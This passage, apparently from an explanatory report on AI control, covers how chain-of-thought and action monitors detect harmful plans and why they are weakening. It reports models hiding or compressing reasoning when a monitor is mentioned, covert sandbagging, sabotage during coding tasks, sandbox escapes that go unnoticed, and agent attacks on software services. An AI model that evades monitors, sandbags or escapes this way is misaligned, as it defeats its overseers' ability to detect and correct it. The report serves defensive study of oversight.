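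Detection may therefore be cheaper than restriction for the developer without being cheaper overall. Anyone judging a claim that it is cheaper overall should check whether the estimate of H₁ includes losses to people other than the developer and its customers.

Competition adds to the problem, because a company that spends time or computing power on safety may fall behind one that does not. InfoCom reports that OpenAI's pause put it at a competitive disadvantage, and that the company did not know whether other laboratories applied comparable standards. OpenAI argues that common standards would let companies keep developing more capable models without penalising those that take more precautions. Andrew Freedman of Fathom, an AI safety group, thought OpenAI's August effort looked genuine, but expected how long it lasted and how strong it was to depend on market pressure and on how hard alignment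 is to verify.

Anthropic and OpenAI differed sharply over pausing. In August, Anthropic argued that its safeguards were good enough to make a pause on its most capable models unnecessary. It later delayed pretraining, the first and longest phase of training, by six weeks for new advanced models. Anthropic said the delay was unrelated to any safety incidents, so it should not be counted with OpenAI's pauses.

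### Released weights

A monitor protects people only where someone runs it. If a developer publishes a model's weights or someone steals them, anyone with the weights and suitable computers can run the model without the developer's monitors, classifiers or emergency stop. Coverage of those copies is zero, so the safeguards in the residual-harm formula prevent no harm there.

Even a few unmonitored copies can allow a lot of misuse, because malicious users can seek them out. Suppose private copies account for only 1% of a model's use, but half of all malicious users choose them. The developer could truthfully report monitoring 99% of the model's use, even though at least half of the harmful plans would form where it cannot detect them.

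A restriction built into a model's weights is copied along with them. If a model never learned how to make a particular pathogen more dangerous, someone who downloads it does not gain that knowledge from it. Permissions and sandboxes do not restrict downloaded copies, because they are set up on the computers where the developer runs the model. The effects of refusal training are also copied with the weights, but further training undoes them more easily than it undoes the effects of filtering the training data.

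Detection remains useful against misalignment in a downloaded model. A company that runs the model as a coding agent has its own reasons to check whether the agent is destroying its files. It can install a monitor, and because it has the weights, it can also train a probe on the model's activations. The company then has to pay for the monitoring itself, rather than the model's developer paying for it, and a careless company may choose not to monitor at all.

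Developers also can't correct a mistake once they have published a model's weights. OpenAI could suspend access to the model that kept getting around its restrictions, and Anthropic could retrain a classifier after researchers found a way past it. Neither response works on copies that other people control, so developers who plan to publish weights have to judge the model's risk without counting on their own monitors.

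## Judging when detection stops working as capability grows

A monitor may catch a smaller share of harmful plans when a developer moves to a new model, even if the monitor itself hasn't changed. The new model may write down less of its reasoning, or carry out plans that the older monitor cannot interpret. A developer can therefore lose the protection despite keeping the model's weights private and paying for good monitoring.

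Researchers expected AI systems to become harder to monitor, but it happened quickly. In March 2026, OpenAI reported that reasoning models struggled to control what they wrote in their chains of thought. In May, *Loss of Oversight*, by Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, drew on 25 expert interviews to assess how AI systems might become harder to audit, monitor and investigate. In September, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra and acknowledged that it was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol. By December, the UK's AISI had measured the same trend in its own tests of unreleased models, which it describes in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026).

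### Solving problems without writing anything down

Models write out their reasoning partly because hard problems have required it. To find out how hard a problem must be before a model needs written reasoning, AISI gives models maths competition problems and requires an immediate answer, with no written working. The researchers estimate how long a strong student would need for each problem, then find the length at which a model gets half the answers right, which is its time horizon. A model that solves 80% of ten-minute problems, 50% of 30-minute problems and 20% of two-hour problems has a time horizon of 30 minutes.

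GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the December findings. The best earlier model tested managed about six minutes. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives AISI's first estimate as 30.9 minutes for Astra and 3.6 for Sol. The horizon grew roughly seven to nine times, depending on the estimate.

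AISI warned in September that Astra might have been trained on some of the problems, which would inflate its score. A separate test makes it less likely that this explains the whole jump. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* used a broader set of tasks, including puzzles and look-ups that require several steps in a row, and estimated that the horizon was probably 15 to 40 minutes. The estimate is rough because Astra solved nearly everything in the set. The same researchers had predicted, using data up to April 2026, that the horizon could pass seven minutes by 2028 and reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade.

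A 40-minute horizon on competition maths does not translate directly into a 40-minute horizon on plotting. To destroy a company's backups, an agent first has to find out where they are, and its searches leave a record. But the agent can write out the ordinary parts of its reasoning and leave out only the motive, as the models in experiments by Bürger and colleagues left out the influence of a patient's sex. The horizon therefore limits how much incriminating reasoning the agent can omit, but the whole plan can be much longer.

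Astra's reasoning also reveals less when nobody asks the model to hide anything. On the tests by Guan and colleagues, a monitor that read only the reasoning did worse on Astra than on Sol at most reasoning lengths. OpenAI attributes most of the difference to short or empty reasoning, and the gap narrowed when Astra wrote more. A monitor that read both reasoning and actions also did worse on Astra overall. A monitor that read only actions did better on Astra than on Sol, though part of the improvement came from a task in which Astra concealed leaked figures more clumsily than Sol.

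Some of the causes will be hard to avoid. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) finds that as models get better at predicting text, the goal of the first phase of training, they also get better at reasoning without writing it down. Some architectural changes have the same effect. OpenAI concludes that models will become harder to monitor through their written reasoning as developers scale them up, although it calls its two measures, unwritten reasoning and control over written reasoning, imperfect proxies for monitorability.

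### Controlling what the reasoning reveals

A model that still writes out long reasoning may choose what to include in it. Researchers measure this ability with CoT-Control, a set of more than 13,000 tasks that each pair a problem with an instruction about the reasoning, such as to avoid certain words or use only lowercase letters. When the reasoning was between 750 and 1,250 tokens long, Astra followed the instruction 60.9% of the time, compared with 16.1% for Sol and 1.7% for the older GPT-5.5 Thinking. AISI's test also ranked Astra above Sol, but with higher figures of 93% and 48%.

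In one example, OpenAI told Astra not to think about a trivia question. Astra filled its reasoning with a description of a sunlit desk and still gave the right answer. Trivia relies more on memory than reasoning, so the example does not show that Astra can work through a long problem while writing about something else. OpenAI tested that separately with maths problems that Astra could not solve without written reasoning. Neither Astra nor Sol solved them without the monitor detecting it.

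Concealment also gets harder as a model's reasoning gets longer. AISI found that recent models still had great difficulty leaving out specified content when their reasoning ran to tens of thousands of words. Suppose a model has an independent 5% chance of revealing something in each 1,000 words. It would reveal nothing in 1,000 words 95% of the time, but nothing in 40,000 words only about 13% of the time. A plan that takes a lot of written reasoning therefore gives a monitor many chances to catch it.

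Most of these results come from tests in which researchers told the model to control its reasoning or evade a monitor. AISI has no figures on how often models do so in ordinary use, and OpenAI stresses that Astra respected security restrictions more often than Sol in its alignment tests. This is a good reason to think that Astra rarely hides its reasoning unless told to, but it is less reassuring to a developer who relies on AI control and so cannot count on the model's good intentions.

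The cause is still uncertain. Earlier OpenAI models did not gain control over their reasoning in this way during reinforcement learning, but Astra did. OpenAI is "fairly confident" that it did not put significant direct pressure on Astra's reasoning by grading it. Its November research points to reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models as possible causes. Developers use more of both with each generation, so models' control over their reasoning may keep increasing even if developers never penalise that reasoning.

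Models' ability to evade monitoring appears to have kept growing so far. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, thezvi reports that OpenAI found GPT-6.2 Astra better than the older Astra at evading monitors of its reasoning in some tests. He thinks such monitors have little value where it matters, or soon will, but accepts that monitors that also read actions can still catch particular attempts at sabotage or escape.

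### Recognising a monitor or a test

A model can use these abilities selectively if it can tell when it is being watched. In 96% of runs of one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, 凤凰网 reports. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading it. The developer can therefore no longer assume that good behaviour in a test predicts good behaviour elsewhere, although considering the question is not misconduct and may not change how the model behaves.

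OpenAI has some direct evidence that telling a model about a monitor changes what it writes. Astra rarely attacked a decoy system by itself, so researchers told it to, and a monitor that read only its reasoning caught every successful attack. When they also mentioned that such a monitor was present, Astra wrote much less and the monitor's recall fell substantially, although they hadn't told Astra to evade it. A monitor that could also read Astra's actions still caught every attack.

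In another test, OpenAI asked Astra to underperform deliberately (sandbag). Mentioning the monitor made little difference, but explicitly telling Astra to evade detection reduced recall to a low level, while Sol remained easy to catch. OpenAI concluded that it would probably be unable to catch Astra reliably if the model tried to sandbag covertly.

Sandbagging is a particular problem because developers use test results to set their safeguards. If a model hides a dangerous ability, its developer may grant permissions it would otherwise withhold. Reading the model's actions does not help much, since a deliberate wrong answer looks like an honest mistake. A developer can look for inconsistent results, such as failure on an easy problem after success on harder ones of the same kind, but a careful model could avoid that pattern.

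### The dispute over recurrent depth

Part of the argument about Astra concerns its architecture. An ordinary transformer passes the information for each token through its layers once. With recurrent depth, it passes the information through some of the layers several times before it writes the next token, so it can take more steps in sequence without leaving any trace in the text. If a model has L layers and runs m of them r times, the number of steps for each token is:

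d = L + m × (r − 1)

A model with 100 layers, 40 of which run three times, takes 180 steps. If those 40 layers run 50 times, it takes 2,060. Each extra pass replaces some of the work the model would otherwise do in writing, so a developer could in principle add passes until the model hardly needed a chain of thought.

In September, The Information reported that OpenAI had used this technique in Astra. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research warned that a natural next step would be to scale it up until models did nearly all their reasoning out of sight. He said this would very likely make monitoring their written reasoning useless, and pointed out that the independent investigation of the Hugging Face attack had relied heavily on the agents' chains of thought.

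Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied that the number of sequential steps in the company's current frontier models, including Astra, is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. In the example, that would allow 180 steps but rule out 2,060. He also warned that confused reporting could set off a race toward models that can't be monitored. At least one critic, Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project, called the clarification great news. The Next Web's *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (2026) notes that Pachocki co-wrote the 2025 paper that asked developers to evaluate and report how well their models can be monitored.

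Pachocki's figure is good evidence that Astra still depends on written reasoning for long problems, but it does not show how much recurrent depth contributed to the decline. OpenAI is "quite confident" that architecture did not cause the increase in Astra's control over its reasoning. But it found in research from November that some architectural changes improve unwritten reasoning, and it has found that unwritten reasoning and control over reasoning rise together. Outsiders cannot check OpenAI's claim about architecture without access to the models.

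Future models matter more than Astra. If extra passes make a model better or cheaper to run, a developer who keeps r low gives up those gains, and competitors may not do the same. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* asked developers in 2025 to consider how their design decisions would affect monitoring. A shared limit on the number of unwritten steps would be easier to audit than a promise to consider those effects, because an inspector could check the limit from the model's design. The limit would not stop unwritten reasoning from improving in other ways.

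### What monitors of actions still catch

If written reasoning becomes less informative, monitors have to rely more on actions. To test how well this works, AISI asked models to escape from simulated sandboxes while a monitor checked their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped without raising an alarm in 45% of the attempts it carried out, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. The newest model in the tests, which AISI calls Derwent without naming its developer, did so in 32%.

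The 45% figure comes from AISI's tests of a pre-release version of Mythos with its safeguards switched off, and it excludes the 64% of runs in which the model refused. If the model refused equally often in every sandbox, it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all runs in the weakest one. The refusals are reassuring about the model's inclinations, but less so about a misaligned model, which would have no reason to refuse, or about a user with a jailbreak.

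The monitor still almost always caught escapes that required the most complicated actions. This gives developers a reason to keep strengthening sandboxes even if they expect a capable model to get out eventually, because a better sandbox forces the model to take more actions that a monitor can recognise.

Monitors that read both actions and reasoning did best. In one OpenAI test, researchers asked Astra to finish a genuine coding task while secretly sabotaging a service. A monitor built for the test and set to flag anything suspicious caught almost all of the sabotage when it read the full record. OpenAI's production system was less reliable because it sometimes flagged the sabotage at too low a priority to page the security team, which can be as bad as missing it when a plan moves fast.

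AISI concludes that monitoring remains useful, especially when misbehaviour is hard to conceal or requires long reasoning. It also sees no sign that the decline will reverse by itself.

### Harm that arrives before the response

A monitor with perfect recall can still fail if the agent works too fast. In OpenAI's replay of the July attack, an alert came more than 30 hours before the breach, and people would have needed about half an hour to review it and stop the run. If a later model carried out the same attack twice as fast, they would still have 15 hours. If the time halved six times, they would have 28 minutes, slightly less than they would need.

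Nobody has measured how quickly this margin is shrinking. Some attacks will always have to wait for an outside event, such as an employee opening an email. Other harms take one command and leave no margin, so an automated monitor has to approve the command before it runs.

A system that holds commands automatically avoids the delay of human review, but it also removes the person who might have noticed what the monitor missed. The developer then relies almost entirely on the monitor's recall, which is harder to maintain as models become more capable. Adding agents makes this harder still. If a company goes from 100 agents to 10,000 and keeps the same reviewers, each reviewer has a hundredth of the time for each agent's alarms.

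### Plans that a monitor cannot follow

A monitor that receives everything in time still has to understand it. Suppose an agent makes three changes to a backup system on different days. It shortens how long the system keeps old files, changes which copy counts as current, and moves a cleaning job to an earlier hour. Each change has a sensible explanation, but together they delete the only good copy. To plan this, the agent has to understand how the changes interact, and a weaker monitor may be unable to work that out.

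AISI found early signs that models' reasoning is becoming harder to follow. Astra's reasoning is generally understandable, but its style is more compressed than its predecessors' and it contains more phrases with unclear meanings. Some of these phrases would probably make sense to a reader with the right context. AISI also has preliminary evidence that Astra's reasoning becomes less legible in the later turns of a long task, which are often the ones a monitor most needs to understand.

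Outsiders may see less of a model's reasoning than the developer's own monitors do. During AISI's tests, OpenAI's interface was supposed to supply summaries of Astra's reasoning, but up to 80% were missing on long simulated cyberattacks. A customer or government institute that depends on such summaries could miss evidence of a harmful plan even if the model wrote all of it down.

OpenAI also found that, in the sabotage test, the specialised monitor read a complete record of Astra's successful sabotage and did not rate it suspicious enough to flag. One case is too few to estimate how often this happens, and the monitor caught nearly all the others. But more text would not have corrected this mistake, because the monitor already had all the evidence.

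### What theory rules out

Two mathematical results suggest that some of these difficulties are permanent. *LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) examines filters that judge an answer by its meaning. Language models can write programs, and by Rice's theorem, no procedure can correctly decide, for every possible program, whether its behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do. So no filter could correctly judge every program a model might write.

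They add that a user can sometimes recover a forbidden answer from text that looks harmless, either by decoding text disguised in a way the filter does not know or by combining several permitted answers. In both cases the harmful meaning depends on what the user does with the text, so the filter cannot find it in any single answer.

These arguments assume that a filter must be right about every possible output, which real filters do not need to be. A developer can block any program that the filter cannot verify, or run it for a limited time in an isolated environment and observe what it does. Blocking unverified programs excludes some useful ones, and a limited run may miss behaviour that appears later. Rice's theorem also gives no estimate of how many harmful answers a filter will miss in practice, and the low rate of successful attacks on Anthropic's classifiers shows that the number can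 be small.

In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) consider filters that have less computing power than the model they guard. Under standard kinds of cryptographic assumption, they prove that for some models, harmful prompts can look identical to harmless ones to any such filter. Roughly, the model has enough computing power to uncover the prompt's actual request, and the filter does not. They also identify a setting in which filtering the model's answers is infeasible.

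This result is closer to how companies work, since they use cheap filters. But it shows only that models with this weakness exist, and that attackers could easily construct the harmful prompts for them. It does not show that current models have the weakness, or that a filter as powerful as the model would fail. It also concerns only filters outside the model, so it does not directly apply to activation probes, which read what the model has already computed. A probe may still fail for other reasons, for example if the model represents a new kind of plan in a way that the probe's training examples did not include.

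Both results count against the claim that an outside filter will catch every harmful answer, however capable the model becomes. Neither gives a date or a level of capability at which detection stops working. A developer can still be right to claim that it catches 95% of harmful plans from a particular model, but it has to support that figure with tests.

### How long detection has to last

In *The Case Against AI Control Research* (2025), the alignment researcher John Wentworth argues that work on control is aimed at the wrong danger. He thinks catastrophe is more likely to come from developers trusting an early AI's mistakes than from that AI scheming against them. He expects developers to ask such systems how to align much more capable ones, receive convincing but wrong answers, and rely on those answers to build a superintelligence (a system far more capable than people at nearly everything).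 Monitoring would not catch this, because the early system would have made mistakes that people could not recognise rather than formed a harmful plan.

The objection is right that even perfect recall would not help against a danger that involves nothing to detect. Detection would still be useful, because an AI that wants to sabotage safety research could produce the same convincing wrong answers on purpose, and developers would have to prevent this as well as honest error. Sandbagging on research is also the kind of behaviour that OpenAI doubts it could catch in Astra, so on this point the evidence supports Wentworth's pessimism more than his priorities.

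Defenders of control reply that detection does not have to work forever. Redwood Research originally argued for control of the first AI systems capable enough to transform research and the economy, and did not expect the same methods to work against vastly superhuman ones. If developers can use the earlier systems safely for a few years, they can use them to work on better methods. OpenAI is investigating several replacements for monitoring written reasoning, including monitors that read activations, training that encourages openness without rewarding concealment, and "confessions", in which a model reports its own misconduct.

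Whether the reply succeeds depends on how much time is left. In 2026, unwritten reasoning passed a level that researchers had predicted for the end of the decade, and OpenAI acknowledges "real uncertainty" about whether its new methods will preserve its confidence in monitoring. A confession is also weak evidence when the model may be working against its developers. The limited period is therefore an argument for using the time well, and a developer who makes that argument should be able to name the next method and what would show that it works.

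Carlsmith examines a more radical claim, that only a superintelligent agent could stop another one. If this is true, control would stop working once such an agent existed, because people and weaker monitors could not stop it. Developers would then need a superintelligent guard they could trust, and before building one they would have to solve the alignment problem that the guard was supposed to make less urgent.

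There are reasons to doubt the strongest form of the claim. A defender may only have to check a plan, which is often easier than inventing one, and people can deny an agent access before it becomes dangerous. A powerful system that only analyses evidence, with no aims of its own, might also help. But these objections are strongest while people still control what the agent can reach. If it has already spread to computers they do not control, a good analysis of its plans may come too late. The claim is uncertain, but serious enough that developers should not plan to rely on weaker monitors indefinitely.

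Others want to stop the decline. In *Suspicious Minds*, an article in the legal publication Lawfare, Cullen O'Keefe and Christoph Winter (2026) argue that advances in AI capabilities must not reduce people's ability to scrutinise AI, because systems that nobody can monitor undermine accountability. They begin with incidents from that year, including an attack by OpenAI agents on the software service RubyGems in May, which independent researchers discovered only later, and a false tip that Anthropic's agents submitted to a real police department.

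Their concern applies even when monitoring comes too late to prevent the harm. After an agent destroys a customer's data, an investigator needs to know whether it misunderstood an instruction, followed a malicious one or deliberately ignored the right one. The answer affects who should pay and what the developer has to repair. If the agent did not write down its reasoning, the record may contain only the command.

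A rule could require developers to report how monitorable their models are, or it could set a minimum level of monitorability. The 2025 paper called for such reporting, and according to The Next Web, the European Union's code of practice already makes it a filing with the EU's AI Office. Reporting is easier to agree on than a minimum because the tests are still changing. A minimum would do more to protect a company that accepts a less capable model to keep it monitorable, since its competitors would have to do the same.

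### Signs that should end reliance on detection

A developer should decide before a release which results would end its reliance on detection, because it will be tempted to explain them away afterwards. OpenAI has promised not to let monitoring degrade further "beyond a limit" unless it finds new ways to show that its models' good behaviour carries over to new situations. Its system card for GPT-6.2 Astra does not specify the limit. When Astra did better at evading monitors in some tests, outsiders had no published figure to compare the results with.

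Falling recall under strong testing is the most direct sign. The invented company from the residual-risk estimate can work out how far recall may fall. It expects 100 harmful plans a year, examines 98% of sessions, stops 90% of flagged plans in time and accepts at most 20 successful plans:

100 × (1 − 0.98 × r × 0.9) ≤ 20

This requires a recall, r, of at least 91%. Suppose the company finds an attack that lowers recall to 80%. If every plan used that attack, about 29 would get through in a year. High average recall on easier attacks would not make up for this, because a capable adversary would choose the attack that works. The company should then stop relying on the monitor for the affected tasks until it has improved the monitor and retested it with new attacks.

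The tests have to include instructions to evade the monitor, and the testers should be at least as capable as the model they are testing. When OpenAI asked Astra to be less monitorable, its reasoning revealed less, but it could not make itself more monitorable on request. The second result is mildly reassuring, because a model that could raise its score could fake a good result, but a later model may be able to do so.

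Growth in unwritten reasoning can give a warning before recall falls. The developer can estimate how much thought the simplest catastrophic plan requires and compare it with what the model can do without writing. Suppose experts think a particular plan would take a strong person four hours to work out. The horizon has already grown almost sevenfold, from six minutes to Astra's 40, and another increase of that size would bring it to about four and a half hours. One new model could therefore close the gap, so the margin is too small to rely on.

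The comparison is crude because sabotage differs from competition maths, and a model may need to leave only part of its plan out of its reasoning. The model could also deliberately underperform on the test. Developers should therefore treat a measured horizon as a minimum. Well before the two numbers meet, they should stop treating the absence of a harmful plan in the reasoning as evidence of safety.

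Harm that comes faster than the response is the easiest sign to check. The developer can have attackers carry out the fastest harmful plan they can find and measure the time from the first alarm to the first irreversible damage. It should compare that time with its slowest realistic response time, such as when an alert waits over a weekend, rather than its usual one.

If the damage would happen before anyone could act on an alarm, a faster alarm makes little difference. A developer whose monitor passes the recall test can hold the dangerous actions automatically. Otherwise, it can remove the permissions those actions need. If it can do neither, it should not run the model on that task.
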